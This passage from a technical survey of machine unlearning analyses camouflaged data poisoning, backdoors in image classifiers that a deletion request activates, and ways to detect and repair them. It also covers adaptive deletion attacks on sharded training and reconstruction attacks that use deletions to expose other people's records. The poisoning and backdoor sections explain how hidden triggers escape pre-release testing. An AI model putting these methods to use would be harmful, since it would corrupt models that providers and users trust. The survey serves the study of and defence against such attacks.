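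A valid certificate protects against this kind of damage because the fake members were in the training set. Suppose a model retrained without them has a 0.001 probability of accuracy below 30%. With ε = 1, the probability that the unlearned model falls below 30% is at most 0.0027 plus δ. Any remaining harm must come from a poor retrained model, not from the approximation.

### Camouflaged poisoning

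In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) introduced a form of data poisoning that takes effect only when the attacker deletes some of their records. They got the idea from Marchant and colleagues' attack on running time, described in the previous section.

Suppose the model is again a simple average, and eight honest users contribute numbers that average 5. An attacker adds 25 and −15, which leaves the average at 5. When the attacker has the −15 deleted, the average of the remaining nine numbers rises to about 7.2. The deletion request is genuine, and the provider's result is exactly what retraining would produce.

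The same cancellation is possible in a classifier. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the model's output is f(x), and the loss on a record is −y·f(x). A poison record (x, y) and a camouflage record (x, −y) together contribute −y·f(x) + y·f(x) = 0, whatever the parameters are, so training on both has the same effect as training on neither. Once the provider deletes the camouflage record, nothing cancels the poison record's loss.

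With more common loss functions the cancellation is only approximate, and someone checking the data might notice the same image under two labels. Di, Douglas and colleagues therefore also used images that keep their correct labels. The attacker picks one target image from outside the training data and a wrong label for it. The attacker then slightly alters the poison images to push the model towards the wrong label for the target, and the camouflage images to push it back towards the right one. No pixel changes by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the altered images look almost the same as the originals.

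The attack worked on neural networks and on a simpler classifier, using CIFAR-10 and two other photo datasets. It succeeded both when the provider retrained from scratch and when it used an approximate unlearning method. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's architecture and could obtain gradients from a trained model, for instance by having the training data. An ordinary contributor would know much less, although the paper also tests the attack on architectures unknown to the attacker.

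Ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the provider deploys the model, but camouflage lets the attacker choose when. Di, Douglas and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that uses a classifier to block indecent images. An attacker could prepare the classifier to let through a particular image of a politician, then request deletion of the camouflage records just before an election. Tests before release would find little, because the poison has almost no effect until the deletion. The attacker in *ReVeil* (2025) relies on this delay to evade a provider that checks each newly trained model for poisoning, and prepares the poison and camouflage records without access to the provider's model.

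The certificate makes camouflaged poisoning more reliable because it keeps the unlearned model close to one retrained without the camouflage, which is the poisoned model the attacker wants. Suppose that retrained model mislabels the target 90% of the time. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model can label the target correctly at most e^0.5 × 10% = 16.5% of the time, so the attack succeeds at least 83.5% of the time. This minimum rises to 90% as ε approaches zero.

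### Backdoors that a deletion activates

A backdoor makes a model give an attacker's chosen label to any input that contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. Most backdoors work as soon as training ends, so a provider may discover them by testing the model. Several recent attacks keep the backdoor weak until a deletion strengthens it.

Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, do this with a deletion request that contains only unaltered images. Their attacker first adds a faint trigger to some training images of the target class and to some images of other classes, all with correct labels. Because the trigger appears under several labels, the model links it only weakly to the target. The attacker then requests the deletion of unaltered images from the other classes. Unlearning them weakens what the model has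 learned about those classes, but the link between the trigger and the target remains.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 28.3% of images before the deletion and on 78.2% to 92.7% afterwards, depending on which of five approximate methods the provider used. These methods removed more than retraining normally would. The model correctly classified 78.8% of the deleted images before the request and 0% to 17.6% afterwards, whereas a retrained model would usually still classify many of them correctly unless the request covered a whole class. Once a model no longer gives an image its correct label, it is easier to make it give the image another one, so these figures don't establish that the attack would work if the provider fully retrained the model.

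Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that a provider could refuse such requests because the attacker may not have contributed the clean images. Their attack deletes only camouflage images that the attacker submitted and the provider used in training. All the altered images keep their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the training images carried the trigger and 3% served as camouflage. The attacker then deleted 250 camouflage images, or 0.5% of the training set.

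The next table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the deletion, along with the model's accuracy on ordinary images. First-Order is a form of gradient ascent, and PUMA reweights the remaining records to make up for the deleted ones.

| Unlearning method | Trigger success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary images, CIFAR-10 | Trigger success, ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharding | 8.9% → 89.0% | 91.4% → 90.8% | 10.7% → 80.3% |
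| PUMA | 13.7% → 87.0% | 93.4% → 80.8% | 13.8% → 80.7% |
| First-Order | 12.7% → 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% | 14.4% → 82.1% |

The two approximate methods also made the model noticeably less accurate, so the trigger might work better simply because the deletion had damaged the model. Zhao and colleagues tested this with control experiments on CIFAR-10, deleting the same number of images each time. The figures match those for First-Order unlearning.

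| Altered images in the training set | Images that the provider unlearned | Trigger success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random clean images | 3.9% → 7.3% | 93.7% → 86.3% |
| Trigger images only | Random clean images | 60.7% → 83.6% | 92.5% → 85.7% |
| Trigger and camouflage images | Clean originals of the camouflage images | 12.7% → 36.8% | 93.4% → 86.8% |
| Trigger and camouflage images | The camouflage images | 12.7% → 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% |

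Unlearning random images from a clean model lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, so the unlearning method causes most of the loss. The camouflage clearly hides the backdoor, because without it the trigger worked 60.7% of the time before any deletion. But unlearning the clean originals also raised the trigger's success by 24.1 points, about a third of the full effect. The remaining 51 points depend on deleting the camouflage images.

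The sharding results would be the most important, because sharding retrains the affected models instead of approximating retraining, but they are also the hardest to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the success rates of all the attacks in the comparison rose by between 61 and 80 points under sharding. One attack used improvised camouflage, made by adding random noise to images with the trigger, and it rose from 37.6% to 99.4%. Gains this large across such different designs suggest that something besides the camouflage contributed, and the control experiments don't cover sharding. *Hidden Poison* remains better evidence that deletion can activate an attack under full retraining.

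### Checking contributors and contributions

Providers can rule out false requests by having people identify records instead of submitting them. A user might select their own photographs from a list, and the provider would unlearn its stored copies. Zhang and colleagues point out that graph networks normally work this way already, because a request has to name an existing account or connection. This is harder for people whose data the provider collected from the web, because they have no account and can only describe or submit what they want deleted.

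A provenance check also confirms that the requester contributed the record. This prevents an attacker from deleting other people's records, including clean images whose removal would strengthen a backdoor. It does not stop Zhao and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker asks to delete only their own data. Refusing such a request would also deny a valid erasure right on suspicion alone.

Provenance records are more useful if the provider deletes more than the attacker requested. If one account contributed both the poison and the camouflage, deleting everything from that account removes both. But an attacker can divide the records between two accounts and close only one. Deleting everything from an account would also remove contributions that honest users wanted to keep, and the model would lose useful data.

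Testing the model after each deletion works well against false requests, because a sudden fall in accuracy is easy to notice. The provider can then restore the old model without breaking any promise, since the false record was never in it. The test is weak against camouflage, because the provider would have to test the trigger or the target image and doesn't know either one. In Zhao and colleagues' sharding experiment, accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.6 points while the trigger's success rate rose by 80 points.

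The provider could also screen contributions before training. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) studies an attack on unlearning that uses informative but benign records, which none of the passive poison detectors in its CIFAR-10 tests caught. Arazzi and colleagues tried three defences against their backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a trigger tied to a single class, never identified the true target. I-BAU, the most effective, finds small input changes that the model is too sensitive to and trains it to ignore them. It reduced the trigger's success rate after deletion from 92.7% to 59.4% on CIFAR-10, still about twice the rate before deletion.

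Differentially private training limits the influence of each record, but its protection weakens as an attacker contributes more records, so an attacker who contributes many can overcome it.

Once somebody discovers the backdoor, the provider still has to repair the model. In *Potion*, Schoepf (2024) considers a provider that has identified only some of the poison records. Retraining without those records brings the trigger back, because the undiscovered ones are still in the data. By Schoepf's measure, full retraining healed 40.7% of the poison, while a method that adjusts the trained model to neutralise the trigger healed 93.7%. But a model repaired this way no longer behaves like one retrained on the remaining data, so it would fail Guo and colleagues' definition of certified removal for any small ε and δ.

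## Deletion requests that depend on published models

People may ask a provider to delete their data because of what its model has revealed about them. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies some of the people in the training data, many of whom then ask for deletion. A request is adaptive if the person chose it in response to models the provider had already published, and non-adaptive if it would have been the same whatever the provider published. Most proofs of unlearning cover only non-adaptive requests. When requests are adaptive, an algorithm with a perfect non-adaptive guarantee can produce models very different from ones retrained without the deleted data, and even full retraining can reveal a deleted record.

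### Why the proofs need independent requests

An unlearning proof compares probabilities that come from the algorithm's random draws, such as the order of the records or the noise it adds. The proof usually assumes that deletion requests don't depend on those draws. Suppose a provider tosses a coin before training, the result affects the model, and the unlearning algorithm keeps that result. If people request deletion only after seeing a "heads" model, every unlearned model comes from heads, whereas retraining would toss the coin again and produce a heads model only half the time. If the requests didn't depend on the coin, the unlearning algorithm would match retraining exactly.

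The problem affects algorithms that draw randomness during training and reuse it for deletions. It does not affect deterministic algorithms, or algorithms whose guarantee depends only on noise drawn after each request. Gupta and colleagues appear to be mistaken in counting the certified removal algorithm of Guo and colleagues as safe, because it draws its noise vector b during training and keeps it until the next retraining. An attacker who knows the training records can calculate b from the published weights, because ∇R + b = 0 at those weights. The attacker could then ask to delete Alice's record if the first number in b is positive, and Bob's if it is negative. After a request to delete Alice's record, that number is always positive, whereas retraining would make it positive only half the time.

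### Sharded training

The clearest failure concerns SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the sharding scheme from earlier sections. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Machine Unlearning*. The provider assigns each record at random to one of k shards, trains a model on each shard and combines the models' predictions by vote. It also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves the parameters before each new slice. To delete a record, it can restart that shard's training from the parameters saved before it added the record's slice, instead of from the beginning.

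SISA, using 20 shards of 50 slices each, processed eight deletions from a collection of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 deletions from the SVHN house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, SISA processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as retraining. The share of images with the correct label among the model's five best guesses also fell by 19.45 points, although starting from a pre-trained network greatly reduced this loss. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only while there were fewer than three times as many requests as shards, but slicing always helped.

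SISA achieves exact unlearning for non-adaptive requests. If nobody looked at the models before choosing which record to delete, the remaining records are still randomly assigned to shards, as they would be if the system were retrained from scratch without the deleted record. An adaptive requester can skew this assignment by choosing which records to delete according to their shard.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. Suppose the training set contains 300 different labelled images, each stored twice, and the provider uses three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for the images in its shard and "unknown" for all others. The vote is correct only if two models return the correct label, so the image's two copies must be in different shards. This is true of about two thirds of the images.

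The attacker queries every image and asks the provider to delete the ones the vote classifies correctly. About 100 images remain, all misclassified. Each has both of its copies in one shard. Retraining from scratch would assign the copies to shards again, and the vote would then classify about two thirds of these images correctly. The probability that the new assignment would put both copies of each image in the same shard is (1/3)^100, or about 2 × 10^(−48). With a negligible δ, an (ε, δ) certificate would therefore need an ε of about 110.

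The attacker needs only the predicted labels, but must be able to have 200 of the 300 images deleted. The attack leaves the provider with a useless model and reveals that somebody chose the deletions selectively, but not what those images contained.

Gupta and colleagues also tested neural networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They split the training data into two or six shards and made every shard's model public. Networks are often overconfident about their training records, so the attacker guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label. The attacker then requested the deletion of all records assigned to half of the shards. If unlearning matched retraining, the targeted shards' models would be the less accurate group half the time. The actual frequency differed from one half, which refutes the claim that SISA unlearns exactly under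 adaptive requests.

### Hiding the random assignment

Gupta and colleagues repair SISA by applying differential privacy to the algorithm's random seeds, rather than to the training records as is usual. Each shard has its own seed, which determines which records it contains and how its model trains. The published answers must barely change if one seed changes. People choose their deletion requests based on those answers, so the requests also reveal little about the seeds. The seeds therefore remain almost as random as they were at the start, and the proof for non-adaptive requests applies with a small correction.

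Their guarantee has three parameters. With probability at least 1 − γ over the sequence of requests u, every set W of models must satisfy

Pr[unlearned models ∈ W | u] ≤ e^α · Pr[retrained models ∈ W] + β.

The inequality is one-sided because Gupta and colleagues want only to prevent an observer from becoming convinced that the provider did not retrain. The observer may become convinced that it did. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) studies a stricter property called history independence, which limits what the provider's system reveals about past updates. History independence with parameters ε and δ implies Gupta and colleagues' guarantee with α = 3ε, but the converse does not hold.

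The repaired version of SISA fills each shard independently, including each record with probability 1/k. A record may therefore be in several shards or none, and a non-adaptive deletion requires retraining one shard on average. If the published answers are (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to the seeds, then

α = O(ε²k + k√(δ/ε)), and

β = γ = O(√(e^(−ε²k) + k√(δ/ε))).

Here O(·) means "at most a constant times". Even with a negligible δ, these bounds are hard to satisfy together. If the constants were 1, a β of 0.01 would require ε²k, and therefore α, to be about 9.2. Since e^9.2 is roughly 10,000, the guarantee would rule out almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants rarely give useful values in realistic settings.

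The repair also limits how many predictions the provider can make before it must retrain completely, because each prediction uses up some of the privacy allowance. If each prediction is ε′-differentially private, the limit is ε²/(8ε′² log(1/δ)). With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 10^(−6), the provider can make 22 predictions. Anyone who can send queries could therefore force retraining without deleting anything. The predictions would also be poor. At this setting, if 100 models agreed on one of two labels, a standard private vote would return that label only 62% of the time.

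In the experiments, much weaker protection was enough to stop the attack. Adding modest noise during training made the attacker's results statistically compatible with retraining, while accuracy fell only slightly. But the experiments tested only one way of guessing the shards, and another attack might still succeed.

### When perfect retraining reveals a deleted record

In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah argue that resemblance to a retrained model is the wrong goal when requests are adaptive. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the records in a database. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a non-negative record does. The provider then publishes the exact sum of the remaining records.

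| Original database | First sum | Records that leave | Records that remain | Later sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {−2, −1, 2} | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 | 2 |
| {−2, 1, 2} | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 | −2 |

The two databases differ in one record, which is −1 in the first and 1 in the second, and that record is deleted in both cases. An attacker who knows how people react to the published model, but sees only the sum computed after the deletions, can tell which value the record had. The deletion is perfect, with ε = δ = 0, so the leak comes from the retain set. The deleted record influenced who else requested deletion, and retraining on the remaining records preserves that influence.

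Hiding random seeds can't help here, because the algorithm is deterministic. Chourasia and Shah prove more generally that an algorithm can satisfy a stronger, two-sided version of Gupta and colleagues' guarantee perfectly and still expose a deleted record. Their proof uses a provider that publishes the median of its records. Suppose five people earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand euros, and Alice earns the median, 50. Someone who has seen the median replaces the records of 30 and 70 with 50. Alice then asks for deletion, and the provider replaces her record with a new one of 90. The database now contains 40, 50, 50, 60 and 90, so the published median is still Alice's salary.

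In the general proof, the requester replaces randomly chosen records with the original median, one at a time. If Alice leaves at step i, the later median equals her deleted value with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is 99.9% at step 13. The requester must be able to overwrite records on both sides of the median, so the proof applies better to a service with many fake accounts than to a hospital database. The example with sums only requires people with similar records to react to the same publication.

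### Leakage through secret state

Chourasia and Shah's second objection applies even when requests are non-adaptive. A provider that keeps secret state can leak a deleted record gradually over many releases, even though each release satisfies the certificate on its own.

For example, suppose a hospital publishes its number of patients with diabetes after every deletion, plus random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. The hospital secretly remembers whether the first patient it deleted had diabetes, and adds 1 to every later count if they did. Adding 1 changes the probability of any published value by at most a factor of e^ε, so each count satisfies the certificate with δ = 0. At ε = 1, if both diagnoses are equally likely, an attacker who knows all the other records and sees one count can guess the deleted diagnosis correctly at most 70% of the time. An attacker who sees 100 counts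 can average their differences from the true counts and guess correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

In Chourasia and Shah's slightly different construction, the provider adds the number of deleted records with the property, divided by the number of deletions so far. One deleted record adds 1/i at step i, and less at each later step. Their proof sums the worst-case leak of each release, ε/i + ε/(i + 1) and so on, and this sum grows without limit. But this doesn't show that the attacker eventually learns the record, because the record's contribution shrinks too quickly to stand out from the noise. At ε = 1, even an attacker who saw infinitely many counts after the first deletion would guess correctly at most about 77% of the time. The objection still holds, because a constant contribution, as in the hospital example, is enough to prove it.

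### A definition that does not refer to retraining

Chourasia and Shah's replacement definition forbids secret state. The deletion algorithm may use the current database, the request and the last published model, but no other information derived from the data. Later models therefore can't reveal more about a deleted record than the first model after its deletion does. The definition also compares the result of deletion with some output that never depended on the deleted record, rather than with the result of retraining.

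They measure closeness by Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and P′ and an order q greater than 1, it is

R_q(P‖P′) = 1/(q − 1) · log E[(P(θ)/P′(θ))^q],

where E is the average over models θ drawn from P′. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. For example, let P be a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and P′ a fair coin. The ratios are 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. At q = 2, the average of their squares is 1.04, and the divergence is log 1.04, or about 0.04. Larger values of q give more weight to the outcomes with the highest ratios. As q grows without limit, the divergence approaches log 1.2, or 0.18, which is the smallest ε that satisfies Pr[P ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[P′ ∈ W] for every W. In general, a divergence of at most ε₀ implies the (ε, δ) inequality in this direction with ε = ε₀ + log(1/δ)/(q − 1).

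In their setting, a deletion replaces one record with another so that the size of the database stays the same. Let D′ be the original database with the target record already replaced. An algorithm satisfies (q, ε)-data-deletion if, for every permitted way of choosing requests and every step i, there is a random procedure π such that, for every original database,

R_q(model after the deletion at step i ‖ π(D′)) ≤ ε.

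The procedure π may depend on how people react to models, but neither its input nor anything that influenced the requests it simulates ever contains the target record. The blank-model unlearner from the first section satisfies this definition with ε = 0, although it would fail a comparison with retraining.

The example with sums fails for small ε, as it should. Suppose the other people react first and the owner of the target record leaves last. The later sum is 2 or −2, depending on the target record, but π must have the same distribution in both cases. The best π outputs each value half the time. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every q.

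This calculation also shows that ε has to be small. The algorithm in this example satisfies the definition at ε = 0.69, even though an attacker can distinguish the two candidate records with certainty. Chourasia and Shah prove that an attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is at most √(2ε) and, for very large q, at most e^ε − 1. The second limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.69 it reaches 1, which is the largest advantage any attacker can have.

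### Privacy for the records that remain

Two theorems connect the new definition to differential privacy for records that people have not asked to delete. Suppose an algorithm satisfies data-deletion with ε_dd when requests are non-adaptive, and each model is differentially private for the remaining records with ε_dp, measured in Rényi divergence of the same order. Chourasia and Shah's first theorem states that if requesters see at most p published models, the algorithm satisfies data-deletion under adaptive requests with

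ε = ε_dd + p · ε_dp.

The argument compares two cases, one with Alice's real record and one with a replacement. The deletion requests depend on her record only through the p models that requesters see. Each model can differ by at most ε_dp between the two cases, so the p models contribute p · ε_dp. Once the requests are the same in both cases, the deletion itself contributes ε_dd.

With ε_dd = 0.01, ε_dp = 1 and p = 5, the total is 5.01, nearly all of it from the adaptive requests. This guarantee is very weak because, by the same reasoning as for log 2, it allows an attacker to identify the deleted record with certainty among up to 149 candidates. To reduce the total to 0.1, the provider would need an ε_dp of 0.018. If the provider updated a public model every month for five years, p would be 60, and each model would need even stronger privacy.

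The proof also has two limitations. It fixes the target's own request in advance, so Alice can't decide to leave because a model has exposed her, although such decisions are the reason to study adaptive requests. It also conditions on the earlier requests before applying the non-adaptive guarantee. If deletion starts from the current model, as in Chourasia and Shah's own noisy gradient descent algorithm, those requests may reveal something about the noise already in that model. The proof doesn't account for this dependence, which is the same one that breaks the proof for SISA, so the true privacy loss of such an algorithm could exceed 5.01.

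The second theorem is that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. Suppose a test on the original model can distinguish two databases that differ in the target record, and a test on the model after a deletion can distinguish two that differ in a remaining record. Suppose also that each test has an advantage greater than a. A requester can apply the first test and then rewrite the rest of the database to record the answer. Once the target record is deleted, an attacker can apply the second test to read that answer. The combined advantage exceeds a², so the algorithm can't satisfy data-deletion for any ε below a⁴/2. For very large q, this limit rises to log(1 + a²).

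With a = 0.9, the large-q limit is 0.59, close to the value at which the definition gives no guarantee. With a = 0.1, the limit is 0.01, so the theorem doesn't require strong privacy. The theorem also assumes that the requester can replace every record except the target. It still excludes some algorithms that are perfect under non-adaptive requests. One is the nearest-neighbour classifier from the first section, because the records it stores can preserve information about a person after their own is deleted.

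### Attackers who saw the earlier models

In Chourasia and Shah's definition, the attacker sees only what the provider publishes after the deletion. Chourasia and Shah exclude attacks that compare models from before and after the deletion because, they argue, the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. The definition alone therefore doesn't protect against the subtraction attacks described earlier.

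But the objection to retraining also depends on information from before the deletion. In the example with sums, the first sum already reveals the target record to anyone who knows the other two. The people who leave pass that information on to an attacker who arrives later. If the first sum is still available, the attacker could look it up and would learn nothing more from the later sum. The objection matters most when few people saw the early models or no copies survive.

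Differential privacy for the remaining records bounds what each old model can reveal about Alice, because her record was still in the database when the provider trained it. A provider that satisfies the conditions of the first theorem therefore has some protection against attackers who kept old models, although the data-deletion guarantee doesn't include this protection.

### How requesters affect accuracy

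Adaptive requests can also make a model less accurate. Cianfarani and Cohen classify requesters by whether they adapt to the model's updates and by how much they know about the training data. An adaptive requester can respond to each update, while a non-adaptive one fixes the whole list of deletions in advance but may see the first model before doing so, which Gupta and colleagues do not allow. A collective requester knows the whole training set, as a guild of authors might if its members coordinate their requests. An individual requester knows only their own record, the published models and the general distribution of the data, like a participant in an anonymous medical study.

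They analyse the most damaging requester of each kind in a simple learning problem. Every record belongs to a group, and all records in a group have the same label. The model memorises the label of each group it has seen and guesses between two labels for the rest, so accuracy falls only when the provider deletes the last record of a group. The requester has a limited number of deletions, so choosing which groups to remove is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity.

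Suppose there are two equally common groups, each with about 1,000 records, and a requester can delete 1,000 records. Each group is small enough to remove about half the time. A collective requester knows both sizes and succeeds if either group is small enough, which happens three quarters of the time. An individual requester has to guess which group to target and succeeds half the time. Removing a group raises the error rate by 25 percentage points, so the expected increase is 18.75 points for the collective requester, 1.5 times the 12.5 points for the individual one.

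Adapting mattered less in this analysis. If the provider retrains after every request, the final model depends only on which records are left. A collective requester can therefore plan every deletion at the start and gains nothing by watching the updates. An individual requester can gain, because the size of one group helps them decide which to remove next. In the best example Cianfarani and Cohen found, an adaptive individual did about 6.4% more damage than a non-adaptive one.

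The experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The requester deleted 9,000 images in batches of 1,000, and the provider retrained the model after each batch. The most damaging requester ranked images by an approximate Shapley value, which measures how much each image contributes to accuracy on average across subsets of the training data. Accuracy fell to 83.2% with random deletions, 81.6% when the requester fixed this ranking at the start, and 62.7% when the requester recalculated it as the model changed.

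This large effect is compatible with the result that a collective requester gains nothing from being adaptive, because that result concerns the best possible requester and ranking by Shapley value is only a rule of thumb. Recalculating the Shapley values improves the choice of images because each image's value changes as others are deleted. Someone with the whole training set could do the same calculation by training their own models, without seeing any of the provider's updates. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of better planning more than the danger of publishing new models.

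Other requesters behaved more like people with privacy concerns, deleting the images that the model classified most confidently or that a membership inference attack exposed most clearly. Updating these choices after each batch made almost no difference to accuracy under retraining. An individual version of the Shapley requester did less damage than random deletion, probably because its estimates were too noisy.

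The results also depended on the unlearning method. When the provider used an approximate method that retrains the model with random labels for the deleted images, the adaptive Shapley requester still did much more damage than the others. With SCRUB, which trains a new model to imitate the old one except on the forget set, accuracy rose at first and then fell only slightly or not at all. Cianfarani and Cohen tested only one architecture and one image collection, and they did not let the provider defend itself, for example by collecting replacement data.

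## Protecting the records that remain

Deleting one person's data can expose someone else's. Suppose a provider publishes the exact median of 23 numbers between 0 and 1. Ten of them are 0, twelve are 1, and the last is Bob's secret number, w. The median is the twelfth number in increasing order, which is 1, so it doesn't reveal w. Alice, who contributed one of the 1s, then asks the provider to delete it. That leaves 22 numbers, and the provider takes the lower of the two middle ones as the median, which is the eleventh number, w. Averaging the two middle numbers wouldn't protect Bob, because Alice could work out w from the result, (w + 1)/2.

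Cohen and colleagues use the median to criticise retraining as a standard. Retraining gives exactly the new median, so any definition that perfect retraining satisfies must allow its release, yet Alice couldn't have learned w without the deletion. They concede that one might blame the exact median instead, because it is a poor choice for privacy even if nobody deletes anything. Their main result therefore concerns a task that a provider can carry out privately once, but not repeatedly as people delete records.

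### Using deletions to ask questions

Suppose a public list contains n people, about half of whom are in the provider's dataset, and an attacker wants to know which ones. The attacker could work this out from counts of how many people in certain groups are in the dataset. With four people, the attacker adds the counts for persons 1 and 2, persons 1 and 3, and persons 1 and 4, then subtracts the count for all four. The result is 2 if person 1 is in the dataset and 0 otherwise. Other combinations of the same four counts show whether each of the other three people is in the dataset.

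*New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) describes n counts that reveal almost the whole dataset as long as their typical error is well below √n. Combining the counts cancels most of the noise. If each count has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the attacker's estimate for each person is off by roughly 2σ/√n. With n = 10,000 and σ = 10, the error is about 0.2, so rounding the estimate to 0 or 1 usually gives the right answer.

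An attacker can use deletions to get more answers from a provider that has published only one number. Cohen and colleagues show this with an attack adapted from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues. Each record is a number from the list, and the same number can occur many times. The provider publishes an approximate count of the numbers whose occurrences leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, such as those that occur 2, 5 or 8 times. One record changes this figure by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to make a single release differentially private.

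The attacker has contributed 3n copies of every number and wants to find out how many people from a certain group are in the dataset.

1. They delete two copies of each number in the group. The attacker's remaining copies now leave a remainder of 1, so the total leaves a remainder of 2 only if the person's own record is there too.
2. They read the published figure, which is approximately the count for that group.
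3. They delete one more copy of each number in the group, which restores a multiple of three, and move on to the next group.

With n = 10,000, the attacker needs 300 million records to learn about 5,000 people.

### The reconstruction theorem

The theorem uses a task that requires far fewer records because the questions are built into the task. The dataset contains ordinary records, which are numbers from the list, and markers, which are empty dummy records. The n questions are public and come in batches of t. The provider must publish approximate answers to one batch, and the number of markers determines which. Batch i corresponds to 3ki markers, where k is the error the task tolerates in counting them. With k = 10, for example, 30 markers select batch 1 and 60 select batch 2.

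A provider can carry out this task privately once. It adds a little noise to the marker count, chooses the batch and adds noise to the t answers. One record changes the marker count or any answer by at most 1, which the noise can hide. This release also leaves most of the n questions unanswered.

Deletions force the system to reveal the remaining answers. The attacker contributes 3kn/t markers before the first release. With n = 10,000, k = 10 and t = 1,000, there are ten batches and the attacker controls 300 markers.

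1. The first release answers batch 10, because there are 300 markers.
2. The attacker deletes 30 markers. The other 270 select batch 9, so the provider must answer those 1,000 questions next.
3. The attacker repeats this until 30 markers remain and the provider has answered batch 1. By then the attacker has made 270 deletions and holds answers to all 10,000 questions.
4. The attacker combines the answers, as in the example with four people, to reconstruct almost all of the 5,000 ordinary records.

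Nobody has deleted an ordinary record, and the markers contain no information about those records.

The paper's rule has a small gap. The provider is supposed to solve the task for every dataset, but the rule permits no batch for some numbers of markers, such as 45. Letting the provider answer with either neighbouring batch in those cases fixes this. The attack still works because it uses only marker counts that are multiples of 30.

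The attack succeeds against any algorithm that solves the task, because it relies only on the accuracy of the answers. It works even if the provider retrains, uses an approximate method, adds fresh noise each time or keeps its algorithm secret. The provider can prevent the attack only by refusing to update its answers or by making them too inaccurate for the attacker to combine. Differential privacy across all the releases together would stop the attack, but it would require making the answers that inaccurate.

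The figure of 300 markers illustrates the scale of the attack, but the theorem is asymptotic and gives no guarantee for n = 10,000. It shows that as n grows without limit, the attacker can recover all but a vanishing share of the records with a number of markers that grows as slowly as one likes. In the paper's private algorithm, the noise on each answer has a standard deviation of √(16t log(1/δ))/ε, which is 271 for t = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. Reconstruction needs errors well below √n, or 100, so at this size the noise that makes one release private would also defeat the attack.

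Smaller batches need less noise but more markers. To reduce the noise to a tenth of √n with the same ε, δ and k, the attacker would need about 221,000 markers regardless of n, which is far too many for a list of 10,000 people but a tiny fraction of a list of a billion. The δ of 0.01 is also much larger than usual. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the version of their theorem with the fewest markers relies on an unusually large δ, but note that it still stops an attacker from reconstructing even 1% of the records from a single release. With a δ of one in a billion, the attacker would need about a million markers.

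### How far the result applies to ordinary models

Ordinary models do not answer a new set of questions each time someone deletes thirty markers. The theorem shows that definitions satisfied by retraining cannot guarantee the safety of the remaining records for every task, but it does not show that any particular classifier leaks them. Cohen and colleagues say that their result doesn't make existing unlearning algorithms bad, and that some could satisfy a stricter definition.

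They also give an example with k-means clustering, a common method that divides records into groups and publishes the average of each group as its centre. Each record belongs to the group with the nearest centre. Suppose seven numbers form the groups {0, 0, 0, 8} and {12, 13, 23}, with centres 2 and 16. An attacker who contributed the 23 deletes it. The second centre drops to 12.5, so the 8 is now closer to it and changes groups. When the algorithm settles, the groups are {0, 0, 0} and {8, 12, 13}, with centres 0 and 11.

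The attacker sees only the centres, but knows that there were seven numbers and that one of them was 23. For each possible size of the left-hand group before the deletion, the attacker can calculate how many records must have changed groups. Of the sizes from 1 to 6, only 4 gives a whole number of records, and that number is 1. The left-hand group therefore had four records with a sum of 8 and now has three with a sum of 0, so the record that moved is 8. In simulations with larger datasets, an attacker who deleted their own records identified other people's records several times with this method. But the simulations used single numbers split into two groups, and it is harder to isolate one record when records have many features.

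Carlini, Papernot and colleagues provide the best evidence from ordinary neural networks in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and measured how often a membership inference attack was right about each image. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the measurement. At a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, the attack recognised 0.1% of the other 45,000 images as members before the removal and 0.6% afterwards. Removing 5,000 random images instead made almost no difference.

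Their explanation is that an unusual image stands out less when the training set contains similar but even more unusual ones, so removing those makes it an outlier. Part of the sixfold increase could come from the measurement, because the 0.1% figure uses a threshold set while the most exposed images were still in the data. But the attack's success rates for individual images, which don't depend on that threshold, also rose. For the ten images affected most, excluding those with duplicates, the average rose from 71% to 90%.

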